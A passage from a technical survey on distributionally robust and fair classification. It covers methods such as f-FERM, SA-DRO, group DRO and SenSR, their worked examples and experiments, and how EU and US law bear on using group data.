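They also trained classifiers on Adult, which contains data from 1994, and tested them on census data from 2014 and 2015. On 1994 test data, most methods performed similarly and a rival was slightly ahead, but on the later data ROAD had a clearly better trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds. The comparison uses each method's best results from many settings, and an analyst in 1994 might not have known which setting to choose. ROAD also gives no numerical limit on the gap, because both the fairness term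 and the divergence enter as penalties.

*FORML* (Yan, Seto and Apostoloff, 2022) reweights the data without an adversary. The learner chooses weights that make the model fairer on a held-out set, which gives no guarantee of fairness under any other weighting.

### A ball around the table of predictions

Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, describe a population only by a table showing the share of people in each combination of prediction and group. Demographic parity holds when every share in the table equals the group's share of the population times the overall rate of that prediction. They measure departures from parity with an f-divergence and try to keep this divergence small for all tables near the observed one. With two groups and two predictions, the table has only four entries however many features there are, so the method can train neural networks on small batches.

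The f-divergence here measures unfairness, and the ambiguity set is a ball that limits how much the entries can change. For small changes, Baharlouei and colleagues use a linear approximation, which adds a penalty on how sensitive the divergence is to the entries. For larger changes, they let every entry move by up to δ. The worst case for the Kullback-Leibler divergence then has an explicit solution, which raises every observed share by δ and lowers every product by δ.

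This solution is quick to compute, but it ignores the requirement that shares sum to 1. Suppose a classifier accepts half of each of two equal groups. All four shares and all four products are 0.25, so demographic parity holds exactly. Yet with δ = 0.05, the worst-case divergence is 4 × 0.3 × log(0.3/0.2) = 0.49, while the largest possible value for a two-by-two table whose shares sum to 1 is log 2, or 0.69.

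Small groups are a bigger problem. If a group makes up 10% of the population and the overall acceptance rate is 20%, the product of these two proportions is 0.02, and the worst-case divergence is infinite as soon as δ reaches 0.02.

In an experiment on US census data, Baharlouei and colleagues trained classifiers on data from California or Texas with a fairness violation of 0.02 and tested them in all 50 states. The version for large changes preserved fairness best, and the one for small changes was more accurate. Both had better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than the existing methods tested. Shifts between states change people's features as well as their weights, so this test is harder than reweighting the training sample.

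### Changing only the group shares

An analyst may expect the mix of groups to change but not the people within each group. Taturyan and colleagues point out that a divergence ball large enough to cover such a change also contains many other distributions. For example, if group 1 makes up 20% of the training data and might make up anything from 10% to 90% of a later population, the Kullback-Leibler radius must be at least 1.15.

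For example, a classifier might have an error rate of 35% in group 1, 10% in group 0 and 15% overall. If only the group shares change, the overall error rate can rise to 32.5%. In the full ball, the adversary can raise the weights of misclassified people directly and bring the error rate to about 83%, so training against that adversary would protect mainly against changes that nobody expects.

Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, give another reason for varying the shares. They prove that training for demographic parity tends to impose the majority's rate on everybody. Suppose the majority makes up 80% of the data and half its labels are positive, while the minority has a quarter positive. Even a classifier that could predict every label must choose a common acceptance rate r, at a cost of

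0.8 |r − 0.5| + 0.2 |r − 0.25|

The best common acceptance rate r is the majority's positive rate, 0.5, which gives an error of 5%, compared with 20% at r = 0.25. All the errors then fall on the minority, and a quarter of its members get the wrong decision. The theorem assumes an idealised setting in which the features and group determine the label. In that setting, with a majority of 80% and a gap of at most 0.03, both groups' acceptance rates are within 0.08 of the majority's positive rate. The result does not extend to equalized odds.

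Their remedy, SA-DRO, adds a parity penalty to the loss and lets an adversary change only the group shares, within a ball around the observed ones. In the example, the adversary has no effect on the best common rate until it can raise the minority's share to one half, which takes a χ² radius of 0.56. With a larger radius, the best rate is 0.375, halfway between the two groups' rates, and each group has an error rate of 12.5%.

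The experiments used COMPAS samples that were 80% non-white and Adult samples that were 80% men. The table gives the results for neural networks, with the share of people in each group who received a negative prediction. On COMPAS, a negative prediction means "no reoffence".

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Negative, minority | Negative, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no fairness term | 68.0% | 0.287 | 74.7% | 46.0% |
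| COMPAS, parity penalty | 66.8% | 0.027 | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| COMPAS, SA-DRO | 66.0% | 0.009 | 62.5% | 61.6% |
| Adult, no fairness term | 85.1% | 0.183 | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Adult, parity penalty | 83.2% | 0.023 | 77.3% | 75.0% |
| Adult, SA-DRO | 82.5% | 0.012 | 84.6% | 83.4% |

The ordinary parity penalty left the majority's rate almost unchanged and moved the minority's rate to match it. On COMPAS, where white defendants are the minority, it achieved parity by predicting reoffending for many more of them. SA-DRO moved both groups' rates to about the midpoint between them, and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point more than the ordinary penalty did.

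Lei and colleagues also split the Adult dataset among four clients who trained a shared model without pooling their records. Women made up 80% of the first client's data and 20% of the others'. With an ordinary parity penalty, the shared model's accuracy for the first client was 74.8%, lower than the 79.0% achieved by a fair model trained on that client's data alone. SA-DRO raised the shared model's accuracy for the first client to 79.3%, while accuracy for the other three fell only from 89.9% to 89.6%. The first client's parity gap rose from 0.022 to 0.041.

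Changing the group shares does not change the demographic parity gap, so the adversary in SA-DRO makes the loss robust, while fairness depends on the penalty. Taturyan and colleagues note that the method therefore gives no numerical guarantee on the gap. Their own method, STABLE, trains 30 logistic regressions, each on data reweighted to a different group share, and takes a weighted average of their predictions. A convex program sets the weights so that the overall acceptance rate stays near a target at many group shares.

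The overall rate changes linearly with the group share, so it can stay near the target as the share varies only if the gap is small. If the shares are spread evenly between 10% and 90%, keeping the root-mean-square distance from the target below 0.01 limits the gap to 0.043. Taturyan and colleagues prove that both the gap and the distance from the target stay bounded on new data, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. The bounds apply to average predicted probabilities, not to decisions at a threshold.

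On Adult and COMPAS, STABLE stayed closer to the target rate than every other method tested. Its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was better than that of the standard fair methods on COMPAS but worse on Adult under demographic parity. Taturyan and colleagues also trained STABLE on census data from California and tested it in 11 other states with different racial compositions. It again stayed closest to the target, but its acceptance rate still varied somewhat with racial composition, because the states also differ in other ways.

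## Worst-group loss and missing or wrong group labels

SA-DRO, from the last section, lets an adversary change the groups' shares of the population within a ball around the observed ones. If the adversary could choose any shares, it would put all the weight on the group with the highest average loss. Training would then minimise the worst-group loss:

min over θ of max over a of E[ ℓ(θ; X, Y) | A = a ]

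A low worst-group loss is itself a fairness criterion. It depends only on the classifier's loss in the group where that loss is highest, unlike parity criteria such as equal opportunity, which compare groups with each other.

### Worst-group loss and parity

Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and half of each group is qualified. Two classifiers both accept 10 of the 50 unqualified people in each group, but they differ on the qualified ones:

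| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified members of group 1 accepted | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Qualified members of group 0 accepted | 40 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Error rate in group 1 | 20% | 12% |
| Error rate in group 0 | 20% | 18% |
| Worst-group error rate | 20% | 18% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 0.12 |

Classifier B has the lower worst-group error but the larger gap. It also accepts more of the qualified people in each group. A lender whose gap must stay below 0.05 would still have to choose A, which refuses ten more of the qualified people than B does, two of them from group 0.

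A classifier can reach parity by treating the better-off group worse, which helps nobody. Critics of parity call this levelling down. It also happens with real data. When Lei and colleagues tested an ordinary parity penalty on COMPAS, the classifier reached parity by predicting reoffending for many more white defendants, who were the better-off group.

Defenders of parity can reply that some harms are comparative. If a lender has money for a fixed number of loans, each loan to one group is one the other does not get, and the gap shows which group bears more of the refusals. The worst-group loss also usually counts mistaken acceptances and mistaken refusals equally, which hides differences that matter to applicants. In group 0, classifier B refuses 8 qualified people and accepts 10 unqualified ones. A classifier that refused 18 qualified people and accepted no unqualified ones would have the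 same 18% error rate, but it would accept only 64% of the group's qualified people instead of 84%.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) defends the worst-group loss using John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. The paper treats accuracy as the resource to be shared out. This suits speech recognition, where every user wants accuracy, better than lending, where an unqualified applicant may want a mistaken approval.

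### Robustness within each class

The two criteria come together if one measures the loss separately for qualified and unqualified people. Let L₁ and L₀ be the average losses of the qualified people in groups 1 and 0. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference, so

max(L₁, L₀) = ½(L₁ + L₀) + ½|L₁ − L₀|

If the loss is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, |L₁ − L₀| equals the equal opportunity gap. With the log-loss, |L₁ − L₀| equals U_log, the surrogate that Taskesen and colleagues use in their robust logistic model.

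*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) builds on this connection between class-wise robustness and group fairness. The radius ρ of a χ² ball around equal group weights sets the strength of the penalty on the gap between the group losses. For ρ of at most 1, the worst-case loss is ½(L₁ + L₀) + ½√ρ |L₁ − L₀|, so a radius of 0.25 gives the gap a penalty weight of 0.25. Adding the same expression for unqualified people also penalises the gap in false positive rates, which covers equalized odds.

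With such a penalty, levelling down never lowers the objective, because raising the lower of the two losses by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the average and takes at most 0.05 off the penalty. Levelling down does lower the objective when an ordinary fairness penalty with a weight above ½ is added to the same average.

### A bound without group labels

Operators of speech recognisers and similar services often do not know which groups their users belong to. Hashimoto and colleagues assume only that every group makes up at least a share π of the users. No kind of user can then be more than 1/π times as common in a group as in the whole population.

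This limits how far the group's distribution can be from the population's. The group is a reweighting of the population in which no factor exceeds 1/π and the factors average 1. Their average square is therefore at most 1/π, and the χ² divergence, which is the average square minus 1, is at most 1/π − 1. A χ² ball of this radius contains every group of that size, whoever its members are. The worst-case loss over the ball is an upper limit on the loss of each such group, and its dual form gives

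loss of the group ≤ t + (1/√π) × √( average of max(0, ℓ − t)² )

for every threshold t. Training searches for the θ and t with the smallest right-hand side. People whose loss is below t then have no influence, and those above it count by the square of the excess.

If a tenth of users have a loss of 2 and everybody else has a loss of 0.3, the average loss is only 0.47. But with π = 0.1 and t = 0.3, the bound is 0.3 + 3.16 × √(0.1 × 1.7²) = 2, which is the small group's true loss. Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of (1/π − 1)², which is 81 when π = 0.1, compared with 9 for the bound above. Their bound also holds, but it is looser when losses vary within a group.

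The bound can be very loose for error rates. If a classifier is wrong about a share e of all people, the adversary can raise its error rate to

e + √( ρ e(1 − e) )

or to 1 if this expression is larger than 1. With ρ = 9 and an error rate of 5%, the worst case is 70%. A group that makes up a tenth of the population cannot have an error rate above 50%, even if it contains every misclassified person. With a radius of 81, the worst case is 100% as soon as the overall error rate exceeds 1.2%.

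The formula also supports the objection that robust training with divergence balls may reproduce ordinary training. The worst-case error rate never falls when e rises, so a classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error. Hashimoto and colleagues credit Hu and others with the related observation that the worst distribution for error rates can consist entirely of misclassified examples. Training with a χ² ball can differ from ordinary training only because it uses a loss such as the log-loss, which penalises some mistakes more than others.

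Such a loss exposes the method to outliers. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, and a good model has the same high loss on everyone with a wrong label and the same low loss on everyone else. By the formula above with e = 0.02, an adversary with a radius of 9 gives 44% of the weight to the people with wrong labels. With a radius of 81, it gives them all the weight. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that high-loss outliers can look just like a minority group, and leave open whether any algorithm can protect unknown groups while ignoring outliers.

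They also say their approach is unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions. The adversary may give extra weight to people who do not belong to a group that has suffered discrimination, and the method cannot enforce fairness as a constraint.

### Users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues considered services that retrain on data from their own users. People who get poor results tend to leave, so their group supplies less data for the next version, which may then serve the group even worse.

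In the main simulation, two groups each gain 1,000 new users per round, and each user stays with a probability equal to the classifier's accuracy in their group. If a group's error rate remained at 20%, its size would settle at 5,000, because 1,000 users would then leave each round, as many as join. At an error rate of 50%, it would settle at 2,000.

The groups started at the same size, and one linear boundary could classify both accurately, but the best boundary for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. With ordinary logistic regression, chance differences in accuracy made one group slightly smaller, the next classifier was more accurate for the larger group, and the difference grew. In most runs, accuracy on the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With a χ² ball chosen for groups of at least 20%, accuracy stayed at about 80%. In a separate test with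 a minority of only 1%, the robust classifier still classified about 75% of that minority correctly.

A theorem supports the simulation by showing that if the worst-case loss stays below a certain level in every round, no group's share ever falls below π. That level depends on how users react to errors, which an operator rarely knows, so the condition is hard to check.

The second experiment tested text autocompletion on 366,361 tweets in what the researchers call African-American English and Standard-American English. They trained five simple language models in the ordinary way and five robustly. The share of training tweets in African-American English ranged from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets using one model's suggestions, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the model.

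Hashimoto and colleagues fed the 1,000 responses into the same model of user growth. Robust training raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, and slightly lowered both for the majority dialect. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the workers retyped assigned tweets instead of writing in their own dialect, and the repeated rounds were only simulated.

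### Group DRO with known groups

If the training data include group labels, the adversary does not have to search for the groups, and group DRO minimises the highest average loss among the recorded ones. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that trains a neural network while keeping a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to that group's weight. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual, and the trained network does not need group labels to make predictions.

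The experiments used three datasets, with groups defined by the label and a second attribute. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the attribute is whether the background is water or land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and the attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

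| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until the network fits the data | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, until the network fits the data | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary, tuned | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Equal weight for each group, tuned | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO, tuned | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Worst-case training can also reproduce ordinary training when the network is large enough to fit every training example, as in the first two rows. Such a network has almost no loss in any group, so it is close to optimal for both the average and the worst-group loss. On CelebA, both methods reached almost 100% accuracy in every group of the training data but only 41.1% in the worst group of the test data.

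Tuning here means penalising the network's weights more strongly or stopping training early, so that the network can no longer fit all the training data and has to trade off accuracy between groups. With this tuning, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points over tuned ordinary training, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The tuning relied on worst-group accuracy in validation data, so that data needs group labels too.

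Giving each group equal total weight achieved most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA but did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this weighting overemphasised the rarest group. They also prove that for convex problems some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as group DRO, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the robust problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

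Models also overfit small groups more. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, only 56 show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to the loss of a group with n members. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training puts more emphasis on the smaller group. With the weight penalty held fixed, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

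When the groups combine the label with the sensitive attribute, as in CelebA, a high worst-group accuracy also limits the equalized odds gaps. If every group has an accuracy of at least 0.889, all the true positive rates are between 0.889 and 1, so they differ by at most 0.111. The false positive rates also differ by at most 0.111. For tuned ordinary training, the limit is 0.522. If the groups depend on the sensitive attribute alone, worst-group accuracy controls parity much less tightly, as with classifiers A and B above.

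### Uncertainty inside each group

Group DRO treats each group's training data as representative, although a small group's data may not be. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) places a Wasserstein ball around each group's data. One adversary picks the group, and another moves that group's data points. For neural networks, the method replaces the ball's fixed radius with a penalty on moving the points. It then searches for the worst position of each point by taking 100 small steps that increase the loss minus this penalty.

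They tested the method on Adult with six groups, one for each combination of three racial categories and two income labels. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the original proportions. The table gives averages over ten trials.

| Method | Mean of the groups' accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.55 | 0.08 |
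| One Wasserstein ball, no groups | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Group DRO | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Group DRO with a ball in each group | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Each group contains only one label, so a constant prediction would have a mean accuracy of 0.5 and a worst-group accuracy of 0. Ordinary training and the single Wasserstein ball give results close to these, so robustness to small movements of the data does little for groups that have little weight in the average loss.

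Using a ball in each group improved worst-group accuracy by 0.05 over group DRO. The standard deviations across trials were 0.06 and 0.04, so the improvement was a little over two standard errors if the trials were independent. The advantage was larger when Konti and colleagues varied the mix of education levels in the test data. Worst-group accuracy was then 0.60 to 0.63, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for group DRO. But they report each method at its best setting, and their method's results hardly changed when the penalty on movement varied by several orders of magnitude. A very large penalty should make their method equivalent to group DRO, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the balls.

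Group DRO is less vulnerable to scattered outliers than the χ² ball, because its adversary can only reweight whole groups, not individual records. If 2% of the labels are wrong in every group, all the groups' losses rise by similar amounts. Noise is still a problem when a small group has much noisier data than the others. Its loss then stays high with any classifier, and training keeps giving it weight that could go to groups that can still improve. Konti and colleagues attribute drops in average accuracy under group DRO to this overweighting of small, noisy groups, but they did not test the explanation separately.

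### Group labels with random errors

Group labels can be wrong because people misreport them or because an analyst guessed them from a postcode or a photograph. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* examines how a fairness constraint on the recorded groups affects the true ones. If a share γ of a true group's members have the wrong label, and the errors leave the group's size unchanged, the total variation distance between the true and recorded groups is at most γ, so a classifier's acceptance rates for the two also differ by at most γ. With γ = 0.1 in each of two groups, a classifier that accepts both recorded groups at the same rate may accept the true groups at rates that differ by up to 0.2.

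For each recorded group, the robust method requires the fairness constraint to hold for every distribution on the observed points within total variation distance γ of that group's distribution. To set γ, an analyst needs only an estimate of how often the labels are wrong. For example, if people are assigned the most common group in their postcode, census data show how often that assignment is wrong.

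This requirement quickly becomes too strict. Suppose each group's true positive rate may be at most 0.05 below the overall rate, and γ is 0.1. The adversary can lower any group's rate by 0.1, so every recorded group would need a rate at least 0.05 above the overall rate. That is impossible, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates. The only exceptions are classifiers that accept every qualified person in the data, which leaves the adversary no rejected ones to use, and classifiers that accept at most 5% of qualified people.

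The paper's other method uses more detailed information, namely how often each recorded group corresponds to each true group. An analyst can estimate these rates from a small additional dataset that contains both the recorded and true groups, but need not contain the features. The adversary chooses the probability that a person belongs to each true group, given their recorded group, their label and the classifier's decision. A linear program finds the worst probabilities that agree with the estimated rates. The version of the algorithm with a convergence guarantee returns a random mixture of classifiers and needs an exact solution to a hard inner problem, so the experiments use a simpler version without the guarantee.

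The experiments used three racial groups in Adult and three education groups in a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The researchers changed between 10% and 50% of the group labels at random. When they trained classifiers as if the recorded labels were correct, violations of the constraints on the true groups grew with the noise. Both robust methods satisfied the constraints on average at every noise level but had higher error rates, generally highest for the total variation method. Without any fairness constraint, the average violation was only 0.023 on Adult and 0.026 on the credit data, so there was little unfairness to remove.

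### Deliberately altered group labels

Assuming that errors in group labels are random is optimistic if people have a reason to misreport their group, or if the software that guesses it makes correlated mistakes. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) let an adversary see the whole training sample and change the recorded group of anyone in it, up to a share γ of the sample. Wang and colleagues also cap the share of altered records, separately from the radius of their type-∞ Wasserstein ball, but Celis and colleagues prove guarantees on their classifier's performance on the true population.

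The fairness measure is the lowest group rate divided by the highest, which should be at least a threshold τ, often 0.8. A few wrong group labels can change this ratio a lot when a group has few accepted members. Suppose a classifier accepts 10 of the 50 members of group 0 and 380 of the 950 members of group 1, a ratio of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If an adversary relabels ten accepted members of group 1 as group 0, which changes 1% of the records, the recorded rates become 20/60 and 370/940. The ratio rises to 0.85, so a clearly unfair classifier passes the test at τ = 0.8.

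To prevent this, training considers only classifiers that accept enough members of every group. Let m be a known lower limit on the share of the whole population that belongs to a given group and is accepted by the best fair classifier. Apart from a small allowance for sampling error, training minimises the error on the recorded data under two conditions:

- The recorded ratio is at least τ × ((1 − γ/m) / (1 + γ/m))².
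- Accepted people recorded in each group make up at least m − γ of the sample.

The recorded ratio may be lower than τ because the adversary could have made the best fair classifier look unfair. With enough data, the trained classifier's error rate is at most about 2γ above that of the best fair classifier, and its true ratio is at least about τ − 8γτ/(m − 2γ).

The limit on the ratio is useful only if γ is less than a tenth of m. With τ = 0.8 and m = 0.1, it guarantees a ratio of 0.73 if 0.1% of the records are wrong, but guarantees nothing if 1% are. No other algorithm could do much better. Celis and colleagues prove that without a positive m, no algorithm can guarantee both reasonable accuracy and reasonable fairness, even if γ is tiny. If m is known, improving the fairness guarantee by more than a constant factor would greatly reduce accuracy.

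In a test on synthetic data, an ordinary classifier was almost perfectly accurate and had a ratio of 0.8. When the adversary changed 5% of the group labels, an earlier method designed for random errors kept the ratio but its accuracy fell to 80%, while the accuracy of Celis and colleagues' method stayed above 99%.

On COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute and 3.5% of the labels altered, the new method raised the ratio from 0.80 to 0.92 but lowered accuracy from 0.67 to 0.60. A post-processing method reached a ratio of 0.87 with an accuracy of 0.65. Against a different adversary, the new method had a ratio of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.61, both clearly better than post-processing. The formal guarantee gives no protection in this experiment, because m would have to exceed 0.35 and women make up only about a fifth of the defendants.

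### What the law allows

Most methods in this and the earlier sections require group labels during training, and a few also require them for each decision. Privacy law mainly restricts collecting this information, while discrimination law restricts using it in decisions.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, which concerns the use of "special categories" of personal data to detect and correct bias. The National Law Review gives racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health data as examples. Sex and age are not special categories under the General Data Protection Regulation, so an analyst who studies bias by sex does not need the Article 4a exception, although the ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

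Providers of high-risk AI systems may exceptionally process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, if the possible bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. The European Commission had proposed a looser necessity test, but legislators restored the strict one, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The permission has applied since 27 July 2026, but many obligations for high-risk systems will not apply until 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

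The organisation may use these data to correct bias only if it cannot do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must use safeguards such as pseudonymisation, control who has access, and not pass the data to anyone else. It must also record why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

These conditions suit methods that use the sensitive attribute only in training, such as the Wasserstein classifiers and group DRO. They are a poor fit for the truncated logistic classifier of Rezaei and colleagues, which needs each applicant's group for as long as it is in use. Article 4a permits processing for bias correction, and one could argue that this classifier corrects bias with every decision, but the duty to delete the data counts against this argument. Discrimination law raises the separate question of whether a lender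 could cap the predicted probabilities of one ethnic group and raise those of another.

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act has since 1991 prohibited employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in hiring and promotion. If a classifier scored such a test, a cap for one group and a floor for another would be hard to reconcile with this rule, as would post-processing that changes decisions by group. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds that include race and sex, which makes any classifier with a different formula for each group legally risky. A classifier that uses the groups only in training applies one formula to everybody, so it avoids this problem, though not necessarily every other claim of discrimination.

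The χ² ball of Hashimoto and colleagues uses no group data, but it bounds only the loss. An organisation cannot use it to measure or limit an equal opportunity gap, so there is still a case for collecting group data under Article 4a. The methods for wrong group labels reduce the need for accurate records but do not remove it. Someone still has to estimate how often the labels are wrong, and the method based on detailed error rates needs a sample with the true groups.

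## Individual fairness through the transport cost

Unlike the group criteria discussed so far, individual fairness requires that two people who are alike in relevant respects receive similar predictions. A Wasserstein ball can express this requirement through its ground cost. If the ground cost of changing a person's gender and its proxies is close to zero, the adversary can replace a man with a female counterpart whenever that raises the loss. A classifier then has a low worst-case loss only if it treats the two alike, so the ambiguity set serves as a fairness penalty or constraint.

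### The definition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a fair metric d, which gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand. If p(x) is the probability that the classifier accepts person x, the classifier is individually fair when

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people

The acceptance probabilities of two people at a distance of 0.05 may therefore differ by at most 0.05. A deterministic classifier satisfies the condition only if any two people with different decisions are at least 1 apart, which is why Dwork and colleagues allow randomised decisions. A linear program finds the individually fair classifier with the lowest loss, but it needs a constraint for each pair of people, and 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs. As with a group constraint, giving everybody the same probability always satisfies the constraints.

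### A cheap move and an expensive one

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, build the fair metric from sensitive directions, meaning directions in feature space that the classifier should ignore:

d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ (I − P) (x − x′)

The matrix P projects onto the sensitive directions, so only the part of a difference perpendicular to them counts towards the transport cost. The weights of a logistic regression that predicts gender from the other features can serve as such a direction.

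Suppose a lender uses two standardised features, weekly hours and years of experience, and the regression gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The lender's classifier adds the two features to get a score. A qualified applicant has 0.5 on both, and the adversary considers two moves of length 1:

| Change in hours and experience | Squared fair distance | New score | New log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
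| −0.8 and −0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.91 |
| +0.6 and −0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

The first move has zero transport cost because it follows the sensitive direction, and it turns an acceptance into a rejection. The second has a high transport cost and little effect.

The adversary can repeat the free move any number of times, so if the features are unbounded, any linear classifier whose score changes along the sensitive direction has an infinite worst-case loss. The only useful linear scores left are multiples of 0.8 × experience − 0.6 × hours. Such a score penalises applicants either for longer hours or for more experience, which a lender might find hard to defend.

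### Sensitive subspace robustness

The training method, SenSR, uses a Wasserstein ball whose ground cost is d², or infinite if the label changes. The radius ρ thus limits the average squared fair distance. By duality, the search for the worst distribution splits into a separate search for each person, and training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of people, and for each person i look for the features x that maximise the loss minus λ d(x, xᵢ)².
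2. Raise λ if the average squared distance moved exceeds ρ, and lower it if the average is below ρ.
3. Update the classifier on the moved people, with their original labels.

In practice, the search tries moves along the sensitive directions first and then moves in all directions.

This requirement differs from the original definition in two ways. First, it includes accuracy, because the loss compares the counterpart's prediction with the original person's label. A constant prediction satisfies the original definition but usually has a high loss. Second, the requirement limits only the average loss across people. If the adversary can raise the loss by 5 for one person in 1,000 and for nobody else, the worst-case loss rises by only 0.005.

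Yurochkin and colleagues prove that if some classifier of the chosen type has a low worst-case loss, with enough data the adversary cannot raise the trained classifier's loss by much on the true population. Errors in the fair metric weaken this guarantee, and more data reduces this effect only if it improves the metric. The proof also assumes that the loss changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of fair distance. If moves along the sensitive directions have zero cost, this assumption requires every classifier under consideration to ignore those directions already. The theorem is therefore informative only if these moves have a small positive cost.

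### Experiments with names and incomes

In the first experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a neural network to tell positive words from negative ones using word embeddings, each a list of 300 numbers that represents a word's meaning. A person's name should not affect the result, so they used the 50 directions in which the embeddings of about 11,000 baby names vary most as the sensitive directions, which required no group labels. They then compared the network's outputs for 94 names typical of white or African-American people and of men or women, and for a sentence about getting Italian food and the same sentence about Mexican food. The gaps are differences in the log-odds of a positive classification, averaged over ten runs.

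| Method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Wasserstein ball with ordinary distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Sensitive directions removed from inputs | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from the test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

A race gap of 7.01 means the typical odds of a positive classification differ by a factor of about 1,100, compared with 1.35 for SenSR. The last row shows overfitting, since using the test names as sensitive directions reduced the gaps for those names but left a larger cuisine gap.

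The second experiment used the Adult dataset, with gender, race and the weights of a gender-predicting regression as the sensitive directions. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when "husband" becomes "wife" or the reverse. Gender and race consistency is the same measure for changes in those two features. The last column gives the larger of the two equalized odds gaps between men and women.

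| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.216 |
| Sensitive directions removed | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.00 | 0.192 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.110 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.087 |

Adversarial debiasing, which targets group fairness, halved the gender gap but gave lower individual consistency than ordinary training. SenSR had the smallest gender gap and the highest spouse consistency, but lost four percentage points of balanced accuracy. Yurochkin and colleagues treat spouse consistency as a test of generalisation because they did not choose husband and wife as sensitive directions. The test is less independent than this suggests, because a regression that predicts gender will rely heavily on those two features.

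Removing the sensitive directions from the inputs already stops a classifier's predictions from depending on them, and it barely reduces accuracy. SenSR's further gains therefore probably come from protecting against small input changes in other directions.

### Counterparts from a causal model

If gender affects education and education affects income, a man's female counterpart may differ from him in all three. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, work out the counterpart from a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each feature as a function of its causes plus an unexplained part U. In their example, G is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and

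education E = G + U_E

income I = G + 2E + U_I

A man with E = 1 and I = 1 has unexplained parts U_E = 0 and U_I = −2. Keeping these and setting G to 0 gives his "twin", a woman with E = 0 and I = −2. The fair distance between twins is zero, and for any other pair it depends only on the differences between their unexplained parts.

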